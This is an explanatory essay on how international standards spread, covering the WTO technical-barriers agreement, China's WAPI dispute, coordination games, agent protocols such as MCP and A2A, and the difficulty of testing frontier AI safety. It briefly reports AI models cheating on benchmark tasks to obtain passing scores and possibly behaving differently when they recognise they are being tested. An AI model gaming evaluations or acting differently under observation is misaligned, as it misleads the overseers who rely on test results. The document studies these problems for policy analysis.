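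Article 2.5 gives governments a reason to follow international standards. If a regulation accords with them and serves an objective that the agreement names, such as safety or national security, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise. A government whose rule departs from the standards and could significantly affect trade must notify other members while it can still change the draft, and must take their comments into account. In an urgent case, it may adopt the rule first and hear comments afterwards.

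Article 2.2 also forbids regulations that restrict trade more than necessary, whether or not a standard exists. The agreement doesn't cover services or what governments buy for their own use.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, interpreted Article 2.4 in a 2002 case, EC–Sardines. European rules allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be called "sardines". Peru wanted to sell a Pacific species under a name such as "Pacific sardines", as an international food standard allowed. The European side argued that the standard did not count because the body behind it had not adopted it by consensus. The Appellate Body held that consensus was unnecessary, so a country may have to use a standard it never agreed to. It also held that the complaining country must prove the standard would be effective and appropriate, which Peru did, winning the case.

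### Which bodies count as international?

The agreement does not define "international standard", but it defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO and IEC clearly qualify. IEEE is harder to classify, because engineers and companies from any country can join but national bodies have no vote.

In 2000 the TBT Committee, where all WTO members have a seat, agreed on six principles for developing international standards:

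- transparency;
- openness;
- impartiality and consensus;
- effectiveness and relevance;
- coherence, meaning that bodies should avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work;
- a "development dimension", meaning that bodies should help poorer countries take part.

Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards body ASTM, takes this to mean that the process behind a standard matters, not which body wrote it. The US government holds the same view, which would allow standards from IEEE or ASTM to qualify as international. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation instead defines an international standardisation body as ISO, IEC or ITU.

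Each definition favours the bodies in which its supporters have the most influence. European countries have many votes at ISO and none at IEEE, while American companies do much of their standards work in private bodies. There are also good arguments on both sides. A definition that excluded 802.11 would leave out one of the most widely used standards in the world. But the EU's list is easy to apply, since nobody has to investigate a committee's procedures, and the bodies on it give countries without large technology companies a vote.

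The Appellate Body came closest to settling the question in US–Tuna II (2012). Mexico argued that American rules for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" should have followed the definition in a regional agreement on protecting dolphins. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a new country could join that agreement only if all existing parties agreed to invite it. It also used the six principles to interpret the treaty, which gave them more legal weight than a committee's recommendations usually have. IEEE could argue that its membership is open enough to qualify, but the Appellate Body did not decide whether a body without national members can.

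IEEE can avoid the question by having ISO and IEC adopt its standards. ISO and IEC publish 802.11 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 8802-11, so China's national body can vote and comment on it. Dorothy Stanley, the chair of the 802.11 working group, was still sending answers to China's comments in a letter of August 2022.

### China's wireless security standard

China began work on WAPI in 2001, the year researchers published their attacks on WEP. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) reconstructs the dispute from documents and interviews with seven Chinese experts. The Ministry of Information Industry set up a group that included Huawei and Lenovo, and the national standards agency published the group's work in May 2003. WAPI replaced WEP with an elliptic-curve method for checking users' identities and a block cipher for encrypting data.

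That November, two government agencies announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless network equipment in China unless it complied with WAPI. They then gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004 to comply. Making WAPI compulsory turned it into a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement.

The government called the cipher a national secret and disclosed it only to certain Chinese companies. Gao counts eleven, while Cromer, in *China's WAPI Policy*, mentions two dozen. Foreign manufacturers had to reach an agreement with one of these companies, but many were their competitors and none had to accept. The manufacturers feared having to pay high fees or reveal their chip designs. A ministry official confirmed to Gao that the Chinese side had asked Intel for more than Intel would accept.

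Intel and Broadcom, two of the main chipmakers, said they would not supply WAPI chips. IEEE offered to include WAPI in 802.11i, the security standard it was still writing. In March 2004 the US Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce and the Trade Representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers. They called the plan a dangerous precedent for using standards to block trade, according to IT World Canada's *US gov't voices opposition to China's WLAN standard*. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reads the letter as an implicit threat to bring a WTO case.

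The two governments settled the dispute at a trade meeting on 21 April. China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise WAPI after hearing from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies, according to a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). Gao adds that the United States promised to relax some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's wish for "market economy status" at the WTO.

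### Would China have lost a WTO case?

Cromer, then a law student at Duke University, concluded in 2005 that China's plan to require WAPI violated the TBT Agreement, because it was a compulsory rule about the characteristics of an identifiable group of products and ISO had already adopted 802.11. After EC–Sardines, it did not matter that China did not accept that standard. The United States would still have had to prove that Wi-Fi was secure enough for China's purposes. Cromer suggested pointing out that the rest of the world considered it secure enough and that nobody had shown WAPI to be more secure.

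This argument was weak in early 2004. Researchers had broken WEP three years earlier, WPA was a temporary fix, and IEEE had not yet approved 802.11i. China could reasonably have called the existing international standard ineffective. The United States might have replied that Article 2.4 also covers standards whose completion is imminent, but it would have had to persuade the judges that completion of 802.11i was imminent at ISO, not just at IEEE.

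The licensing terms were much harder to defend. Cromer points out that the Chinese government could have offered licences to every manufacturer on equal terms. Users would have been just as safe, so restricting licences to named Chinese firms probably went further than security required. The restriction may also have broken an older WTO rule against treating imported goods less favourably than domestic ones.

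No WTO panel ruled on the WAPI dispute. The agreement gave the United States a legal argument and a credible threat, but China had other reasons to back down. By April 2004 only one Chinese company, Founder, had obtained certificates for WAPI products. Two ministry officials told Gao that its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to make. If the ban had taken effect in June, Chinese shops would have had almost no replacements for the banned products. That may have mattered as much as the threat of a WTO case.

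### The vote at ISO and IEC

In July 2004, China took WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with IEEE's 802.11i. Voting on both ended on 7 March 2006. Gao reports that 24 of the 31 countries voting on 802.11i supported it, while WAPI received 8 of 30 votes. InformationWeek reported different figures, 86% support for 802.11i and 22% for WAPI, but WAPI lost badly on either set.

IEEE argued that 802.11i was open to everyone, had drawn on contributions from about 30 countries, and worked with the huge number of wireless devices already in use. Several national bodies made similar points in comments on their votes, complaining that WAPI had been developed in a relatively closed way, that it seemed incompatible with 802.11i, and that China had not disclosed some of the technology, including the security algorithms. According to the Linux Wireless wiki, China declassified the cipher in January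 2006, but by then the five-month ballot was more than half over. Some members worried that WAPI could contain a back door. Dual EC, which ISO had published the year before, probably did contain one.

In the Chinese account, the process was unfair from the start. Three of China's five experts missed the first meeting, in Florida in November 2004, because the United States had refused them visas. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. China Daily (2005) reported the delegation's complaint that "international monopoly forces" had blocked WAPI. After the ballot, the group behind WAPI accused IEEE of spreading false information. CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) reports the group's claims that 802.11i had hundreds of technical loopholes and that the result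 was not final, because a meeting to resolve comments was still to come. The group later claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence against IEEE. China appealed to ISO to overturn the vote, and its delegation walked out again at a meeting in Prague that June.

Some of these complaints were justified. Losing three experts to visa refusals was a disadvantage in a technical debate. Other countries' standards bodies also remarked on the intense lobbying during the ballot, when IEEE's working group circulated detailed arguments against WAPI. Two years earlier, IEEE's standards president had said the association would not take a position, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Top US Officials Successfully Defend IEEE's WiFi Standard*. But lobbying is unlikely to explain such a wide margin. Most of the voting countries had plenty of 802.11 equipment and none that used WAPI, and China had kept the cipher secret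 for most of the time other countries might have spent examining it.

### How WAPI ended up in phones

The 2004 deal covered only the compulsory standard. In December 2005 three Chinese ministries told public bodies to give priority to domestic wireless technology in their purchasing. The TBT Agreement did not cover this instruction, and China had not joined the WTO's separate agreement on government purchasing.

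China also tried ISO and IEC again in October 2009, proposing WAPI as an alternative security method for 802.11. IEEE 802, the committee above the 802.11 group, replied that China's evidence did not show serious loopholes in the existing standards. The proposal won a majority in January 2010, with the US and British bodies among its main opponents, but WAPI did not displace 802.11i.

China could promote WAPI more effectively through phones, because every model needed government approval. For years foreign makers had to disable Wi-Fi on phones they sold in China. China Daily's *Cell phone puzzle* (2010) cites a poll in which 58% of people who had bought smuggled 3G phones were attracted by the Wi-Fi. In 2009 the ministry told US officials that it would approve Wi-Fi phones if they also supported WAPI. It said no written measure required this, according to a US paper submitted to the WTO's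 TBT Committee. MacRumors' *Apple Continues to Make Progress on Chinese Wi-Fi-Capable iPhone* (2010) reported that by May 2010 Chinese regulators had cleared the radio frequencies of what appeared to be an iPhone with WAPI.

This requirement was much less of a burden on manufacturers than the 2004 plan. A person quoted by China Daily said that adding WAPI took only a software update. The cipher was now public, and the phones could still use ordinary Wi-Fi, so manufacturers gave up very little for access to the Chinese market. The requirement put WAPI into many phones but didn't give their owners much reason to use it. It was also harder to challenge legally because it was unwritten, and the TBT Agreement defines a technical regulation as a document.

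### What the agreement could mean for AI rules

Suppose ISO and IEC published a standard for testing the safety of AI in cars. WTO members that regulated such cars would have to use the standard as a basis for their rules, unless it was ineffective or inappropriate. A country could still adopt a stricter rule if it wanted a level of safety that the standard did not achieve. After EC–Sardines, a country that challenged the stricter rule would have to prove that the standard was good enough to achieve that level. That would be difficult if experts disagreed about how to measure safety, so the agreement would probably do little to align countries' rules until they had a test they trusted.

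A standard from NIST alone probably would not create this duty, because other countries' bodies can't join NIST. ISO and IEC would have to adopt it first.

The agreement's reach over AI is also uncertain because it covers only goods. Software that controls a car's brakes is part of a product. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers and serves foreign users online looks more like a service, and a model that people download is harder to classify. Services come under another WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has no equivalent of Article 2.4 and only requires judges to take international standards into account when they assess certain domestic rules. Companies sell access to many of the most capable models as an online service, so the stronger duty in Article 2.4 may not apply to those models.

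Trade law applies even less to rules about what happens inside an AI company. The TBT Agreement covers production methods related to a product, which might include how a developer tests a model before selling it. A requirement to investigate accidents during research would be harder to fit that definition, and if a company uses a model only internally, there is no import to regulate. Cihon thinks market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research, and trade law does not spread them either.

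Governments that don't want to follow an AI standard could also cite national security, which the agreement recognises as a legitimate objective. Even a country that lost a case might not have to change its rules, because losing governments can now stall a ruling by appealing. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

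## Do AI safety standards have what made encryption and Wi-Fi standards spread?

Trade law would do little to make AI companies follow rules about their own research, so safety standards need other ways to spread. Cihon argued in 2019 that some standards, but not all, have them. AI companies have since adopted several shared standards, and their reasons for doing so help test his argument.

### Cihon's case for standards

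Cihon worried that countries competing to attract AI companies would weaken their rules. Such races are rarer than people often assume, because policies and investments change slowly, but he thought the stakes in AI made one more likely. A new treaty organisation might suit the problem, but governments would have to create it first, whereas ISO, IEC and IEEE already had committees, voting rules and long experience of getting experts to agree.

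He expected standards to spread good practice to laboratories that paid little attention to safety. ISO 27001, the information security standard, had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries in 2017. He also thought standards could build trust between rivals. Two laboratories may each be willing to take precautions but fear that the other won't. They could reassure each other by publishing all their research, but this might give away dangerous methods. If both hold a certificate for the same safety procedure, each learns something about how the other works without seeing its research. Governments could agree on how to measure what an AI system can do before they tried to agree on limits.

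Cihon's modest example of a safety standard would have researchers write down, before starting a project, exactly what the system was supposed to do, what they had done to make it robust, and how they would monitor and control it. Later standards could sort projects by risk and require outside certification, perhaps with monitoring of large amounts of computing hardware. Cihon acknowledged that standards could also do harm, because they make a technology cheaper to sell across borders, which brings in more money for research and might speed up an AI race.

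Cihon did not expect the market to spread a safety standard for basic research. A customer can ask a supplier to certify a product, but it has no contract covering an experiment that may never lead to a product. He found precedents in safety standards for cars and nuclear plants, but none for basic research. He thought AI researchers themselves would have to make a concerted effort to establish such a standard.

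### Coordination and the prisoner's dilemma

The theory behind this limit comes from Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000), which distinguishes two problems that standards are used to solve. In a coordination problem, everyone gains by doing the same thing. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all made an effort, but each gains by leaving the effort to others. The paper also separates physical effects, such as smoke drifting over a border, from the effects of one country's policies on another.

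In these terms, Cihon's network standards, such as 802.11, solve coordination problems, and his enforced standards, such as ISO 14001, deal with prisoner's dilemmas. He notes that 802.11 describes a product while ISO 14001 describes a process, but the difference in incentives matters more for how the standards spread.

Suppose two firms have to choose between two wireless standards, one of which is technically better. In each cell of the table, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

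| | B chooses the better standard | B chooses the other standard |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses the better standard | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses the other standard | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B uses the poorer standard, A gets 2 by matching it and nothing by choosing the better one. Once both firms use the same standard, whichever it is, neither gains by switching alone. A firm that doesn't know what its competitor will do should choose the better standard if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the competitor will too. At exactly 40%, both choices bring 1.2 on average (0.4 × 3 and 0.6 × 2). The firms may need someone to bring them together, but their agreement doesn't need policing.

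Now suppose the firms are deciding whether to adopt a safety standard that costs money and delays their products. Both are better off if both adopt it, for example because an accident at either firm would damage trust in the whole industry.

| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by adopting and 1 by skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore skip and get 1, although each would get 3 if both adopted.

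A penalty of 2 for skipping makes adopting the best choice for A whatever B does. If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 2 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by adopting and −1 by skipping. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because without one a firm gains exactly 1 by skipping in either case.

The penalty must also be likely. If inspectors catch only one in four firms that skip, a penalty of 2 costs a firm 0.5 on average, which is less than it gains by skipping. The penalty would then have to exceed 4 to deter it. A lost contract works as well as a fine if it costs the firm as much.

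### The standards AI companies adopted by choice

Some AI standards clearly resemble 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, because they let different products work together. One example is a shared protocol for connecting AI agents, which are systems in which a model carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a database. If five AI applications each need their own connector for 200 services, developers have to write 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service has to support the protocol once, for a total of 205 implementations.

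Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Competing products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, soon supported it. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that connect AI applications to tools and data.

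In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new body sits under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. In the announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), a Google executive wanted developers to be confident that their work would be interoperable, and a Cloudflare executive valued the freedom to change vendors. Companies with these motives don't need a regulator to make them adopt MCP.

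Monthly downloads of MCP's software kits for two programming languages reached 97 million by late 2025. They had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems often download the same package many times, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of users. The Agentic AI Foundation has also attracted members outside the United States. In February 2026, it announced 97 new members, including Huawei, Lenovo and Hitachi (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

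Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find each other and hand over tasks, followed a similar path. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google launched A2A in April 2025, and IBM merged its competing protocol into it that August. IBM's decision fits the coordination table, where a firm does better by matching the others than by holding out. A year after the launch, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported support from more than 150 organisations.

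Roberts and Ziosi wrote in 2025 that there had been comparatively little demand for standards to connect advanced AI systems, because AI was not like a railway gauge. The growth of MCP and A2A has made that out of date, at least for agents, but it doesn't affect their related point that companies need more encouragement to adopt safety standards.

Labels that show where a picture or video came from have some, but not all, of what made encryption and Wi-Fi standards spread. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders in 2021 included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for them. A camera or an image generator attaches a digitally signed record of how it made the file, and other software can check whether anyone has changed the file or the record since.

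These labels become more informative to viewers as more people use them. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 real photographs and 10 fakes, and none of the fakes has a label. If 10% of the real photographs are labelled, 900 are not, so only 1 in 91 unlabelled pictures is fake. If 99% are labelled, only 10 are not, so half of the unlabelled pictures are fake. Honest publishers therefore gain when others adopt C2PA, just as Wi-Fi users gain when others adopt 802.11. But someone who wants to deceive people can remove the label or take a screenshot, and a C2PA label doesn't prove that a picture shows what its caption claims.

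### The rules that resemble limits on pollution

Many of the measures that worry safety researchers most have the incentives of the second table.

| Rule | Gain when others adopt it too | Gain from skipping it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | more tools and agents to connect to | almost none | 802.11 |
| C2PA | labels become more informative | deceivers avoid exposure | 802.11, for honest publishers |
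| Security of model weights | fewer thefts that harm everyone | lower costs and faster research | emission rules |
| Testing before release | fewer accidents that damage the industry | an earlier launch | emission rules |
| Limits on release | less risk from dangerous models | sales that careful competitors give up | emission rules |

Unlike typical polluters, AI developers have some reasons of their own to take precautions. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer therefore wants to protect them, but not necessarily as well as the public would like. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $4 billion, and that extra security costing $200 million would cut the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. On average, the security would save the developer only $100 million, so the developer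 has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save everyone together $500 million.

Testing before release can also help a developer, especially when it finds errors that customers would notice. But tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack mainly protect people who never bought it. A limit on release is even harder to follow voluntarily, because a competitor that ignores it can take the developer's customers.

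### Pressure from customers, insurers and courts

A standard that depends on enforcement can still spread if companies lose money by ignoring it, and the pressure to comply need not come from a government. ISO 14001 reached many countries partly because customers abroad wanted it. Cihon expected multinational companies to ask for AI standards too, and noted that following a standard can lower a firm's insurance premiums and help protect it in court.

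The evidence on AI customers is weak so far. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi that companies were beginning to use some AI standards, including the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, but that this was the exception. They noted that a certificate for a language model might soon lose its value because developers keep changing the models. Certifying the organisation avoids this problem but gives the customer less information about the model.

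Customers may also want different protections than the public does. A bank that buys access to a chatbot cares whether the chatbot leaks its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other customers from using the same model to write malicious software. Some large buyers do take part in AI standards work. JPMorgan Chase and American Express joined the Agentic AI Foundation in February 2026, but the foundation works mainly on connecting agents, which helps its members directly.

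Cihon's evidence on insurance and liability came from outside AI. He cited a student study of cybersecurity certification, which he had co-written, and a proposal to reduce the liability of certified AI developers. Insurance may also be a weak incentive to adopt a standard. Suppose a policy covers up to $100 million in damage, and a safety standard reduces the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer can cut the premium by about $1 million, which won't persuade a firm to adopt a standard that costs $3 million a year. Damage above $100 million doesn't affect the premium, so the insurer has no reason to reward precautions against a much larger disaster.

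Courts give firms a reason to follow an industry standard, because a judge may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, whereas a law can set a penalty before anything goes wrong. Insurers and courts are therefore more likely to help with frequent, moderate harms than with rare and very large ones.

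### Safety rules inside a protocol

A network standard can also spread a safety rule, as the Wi-Fi label brought AES into cheap home routers. Cihon imagined software for building AI that would prompt a researcher to consider the risks before it trained a model.

MCP already does something like this for security. When a user connects an AI application to a private account, an authorisation server checks the user's permission and sends the application a code, which the application exchanges for access. An application that deals with several of these servers could send a code to the wrong one. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July 2026 version requires applications to check which server issued a code before using it. The project updated its main software kits the same day, so many developers can adopt the new version without implementing it all themselves.

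The rule still has a gap because it requires applications to check a server's identity but only recommends that servers identify themselves. WEP, the broken Wi-Fi encryption method, also made an important precaution only a recommendation. MCP's maintainers, however, can replace old features faster than router owners replaced their equipment. Their new policy gives developers at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed.

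The new version also makes it easier for a tool to stop and ask the user for confirmation. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before an agent runs a query that would delete data. MCP doesn't require every tool to ask, so a developer who finds the question annoying can leave it out.

Someone could try to extend this approach to the safety of the models themselves. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, lets an agent present a digitally signed card that proves its identity. Tools could, in principle, refuse any agent whose card lacked a certificate of pre-release testing. A signature would show who had issued the certificate, but not whether the tests were any good. A tool maker that enforced the rule would also lose customers to competitors that ignored it. Tool makers would therefore face the prisoner's dilemma again, even though the protocol is a network standard.

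The companies behind a protocol could get round this by making the certificate compulsory for everyone, as the Wi-Fi Alliance did with better encryption. They would have to be willing to exclude a model their customers wanted to use, possibly even one the companies had made themselves. Even then, the rule would apply only when an agent connected to something, so it couldn't stop thieves from copying a model's weights or show how a developer used a model inside the company before release.

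### Why rivals might want a common floor

The payoff table covers a single decision, but AI developers release models repeatedly. Suppose two firms both adopt the safety standard, and each will keep to it until the other skips it, after which neither will adopt it again. A firm that skips gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Firms that expect to compete for many years could therefore keep to the standard without any outside penalty.

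This works only if each firm can tell when the other has skipped, and Cihon's certificates would help with that. It also fails if a firm cares little about later rounds. A developer that expects the first very capable system to win the whole market has little reason to fear losing its competitor's cooperation afterwards.

A company may want its rivals to follow a common rule. DuPont wanted one for ozone-depleting chemicals after American regulation had restricted the company. An AI developer that no government restricts has less reason to ask for such a rule, although it might if it already spends more on safety than its competitors.

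The Agentic AI Foundation is evidence that AI rivals can set up a shared organisation quickly when they all gain from it. Leading developers have shown less interest in formal safety standards. Cihon found in 2019 that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee that feeds into ISO and IEC's work on AI. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several developers, including OpenAI, were still largely absent from such bodies. These developers had no tradition of taking part, and their products would work without the standards.

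These developers do write safety guidance together through faster groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. That suggests some interest in common practices, but a company can help write guidance without having to follow it. Companies also have a reason to choose rules they already meet, since these require no changes from them and may put pressure on smaller competitors.

### Leaders and followers

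Standards therefore seem more likely to make the least careful developers safer than to change what the leading ones do. Committees mostly write down methods that somebody has already tried, and ISO typically takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, so Roberts and Ziosi would leave "leading-edge" work, such as new ways to test models, to industry groups and government AI safety institutes. ISO 14001 had its clearest success with firms in the middle of the market, which also suggests that standards do less to change the leaders.

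The value of such a floor depends on where the danger comes from. A standard that takes two years to write will usually be out of date for the companies building the most capable models, so it helps less if most of the danger comes from those models. The delay does less damage if much of the danger comes from companies that reach the same abilities later, with less money and fewer safety staff. A company two years behind the leaders would be building the equivalent of today's best models at about the time a committee finished writing down the best precautions known now.

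## Can the safety of a frontier model be specified and tested well enough to standardise?

A committee can only write down precautions that someone knows how to describe and check. This is fairly easy for a cipher such as AES. Every correct AES program turns the same key and data into the same output, so a tester needs only a list of right answers. Nobody has such a list for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The result of an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, depends on the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use and the scoring method.

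The scoring method alone can change the result greatly. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 30% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 30% success rate. A tester who allows five, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report about 83% (1 − 0.7^5), assuming the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is more useful for judging an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one for a customer who needs the job done the first time.

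Cryptographers spent years attacking AES in public, and because the cipher has stayed the same since 2001, every product that uses it benefits from their work. But AI developers release new models several times a year, and testers have to judge each one separately.

### How one model can get several scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation runs the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that tests models in interactive environments that people can solve. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tasks and passes on its actions. The lower score came from a harness that treats every company's models alike, and the higher came from one with features OpenAI had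 designed for managing the information a model works with during a long task.

A buyer comparing several companies' models would probably want the lower score, because it was measured under the same conditions as the other models' scores. Someone worried about misuse should pay more attention to the higher score, since a skilled attacker will use the best software available. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, whether Astra needed them would depend on the harness used.

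In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported three "time horizons" for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The three figures differed because METR scored cheating in different ways, and METR did not consider them robust. A model cheats if it gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer online. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 60% when it counts as success, and 50% (40 out of 80) when the tester excludes the runs with cheating.

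Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, runs automatic tests on a model's code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model could write correct code every time and still lose up to 16% of the marks. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push their scores up. These faults arose in a test of whether code works, which is much easier to define than safety.

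Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, so even a sound benchmark may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

### NIST's guidance for testers

NIST has mostly responded with guidance on how to test, without saying what score a model should get. In January 2026 its AI centre, now called CAISI, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents. NIST said in its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

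According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST wants evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then choose benchmarks and state whether each one measures it directly or indirectly. A computer security quiz, for instance, only indirectly measures whether a model can break into a network, because a model might know the answers and still be unable to break in.

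Evaluators also have to set the conditions of the test. NIST wants them to consider whether the results will be comparable between models and relevant to real use. They should also control how much computing a model uses, since it may score higher if it can do more reasoning. Whether to allow internet access is especially important because a model may look up the answers. Evaluators' reports should give a margin of error and claim no more than the benchmark can support.

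Guidance like this would make it easier to see why Astra had two scores, but evaluators would still have to decide which one should count. NIST also accepts that automated benchmarks suit only some questions. They work best for structured tasks with stable answers that a computer can check, and less well where the answer is subjective or people take part. One such safety question is whether a chatbot gradually makes a lonely user dependent on it.

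Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, its accuracy on that set is 80%, but its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, by the usual 95% margin of error. A competitor that scored 84% on the same set might therefore be no better. NIST recommends a statistical method that can often estimate this uncertainty more precisely, and illustrated it with results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

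The margin of error assumes that the 100 questions are a fair sample of all questions of that kind. That is reasonable for school arithmetic, but much harder to defend for dangerous uses of AI, because nobody has a full list of possible misuses to sample from.

NIST has also drafted a method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes this draft, AI 200-2, as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital could use its four stages to design an assessment around its own needs. The hospital would probably learn more from this than from a general benchmark, but its results would be hard to compare with those of a hospital that used a different assessment. AES, by contrast, spread partly because everyone used the same test.

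Testers outside the United States have already noticed AI 800-2, even as a draft. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published its own guidance on automated evaluations in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026) does not cover evaluations of agents, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to them. It refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for the extra problems agents raise, such as how to design the software around them. The network also left out the interpretation of results and adversarial tests, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards. It could therefore publish common practices without having to agree on some of the hardest questions about safety.

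### Questions that developers can't see

A developer that has the test questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model then scores higher on those questions than it would on similar ones. In July 2026 NIST started AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps its test data private. Many public leaderboards can't offer this protection, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* points out.

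Participation in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme is voluntary. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes two ways to join. Specialists can supply original data and a task in their field, and NIST tells them how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit a model, and NIST tells them how it compares with others on the same measures. Both must accept the programme's rules. The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE does not yet test whether a model is dangerous.

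Keeping the data secret stops outsiders from checking a benchmark for mistakes. Developers and foreign governments have to trust NIST to have written good questions and scored the answers correctly. They don't need such trust to check an AES program, because they can run the published test vectors themselves. Having several institutes hold separate sets of secret questions might help, since a large disagreement between their results would suggest a problem with one of the tests.

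### Measuring whether a model helps people

Some of the most important safety questions are about what people could do with a model's help. A model that scores well on biology questions may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. "Uplift" means the improvement in what people can do with access to AI. On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft, SP 2400-801, on how to evaluate uplift, and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. In the title of NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and US agencies now write it instead of "AI".

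Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial. They give everyone the same task but let only a randomly chosen group use the model. Suppose 10 of 50 people finish the task without the model and 20 of 50 finish it with the model. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38. A regulator would have trouble setting a limit with such a wide range, and a more precise trial would need many more people.

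An evaluator also has to choose what to compare the model with. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the earlier Opus 4.6. Each participant used one of them and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This measures how much Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.6, and the improvement over working without AI could be much larger. The result also covers only one programming task, and METR published it as a research note, which had less review than its full studies.

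Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials about the problems they face. They were developing solutions that included shared libraries of tasks and test software with numbered versions, so that a later team can repeat a study under the same conditions. A standards body could adopt ideas like these before experts agree on how much uplift is too much.

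Trials of dangerous abilities are especially hard to design because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon. They have to use a harmless task that requires similar skills, and even if the trial is carefully run, people can still dispute how similar the two tasks are.

### Four obstacles for formal standards bodies

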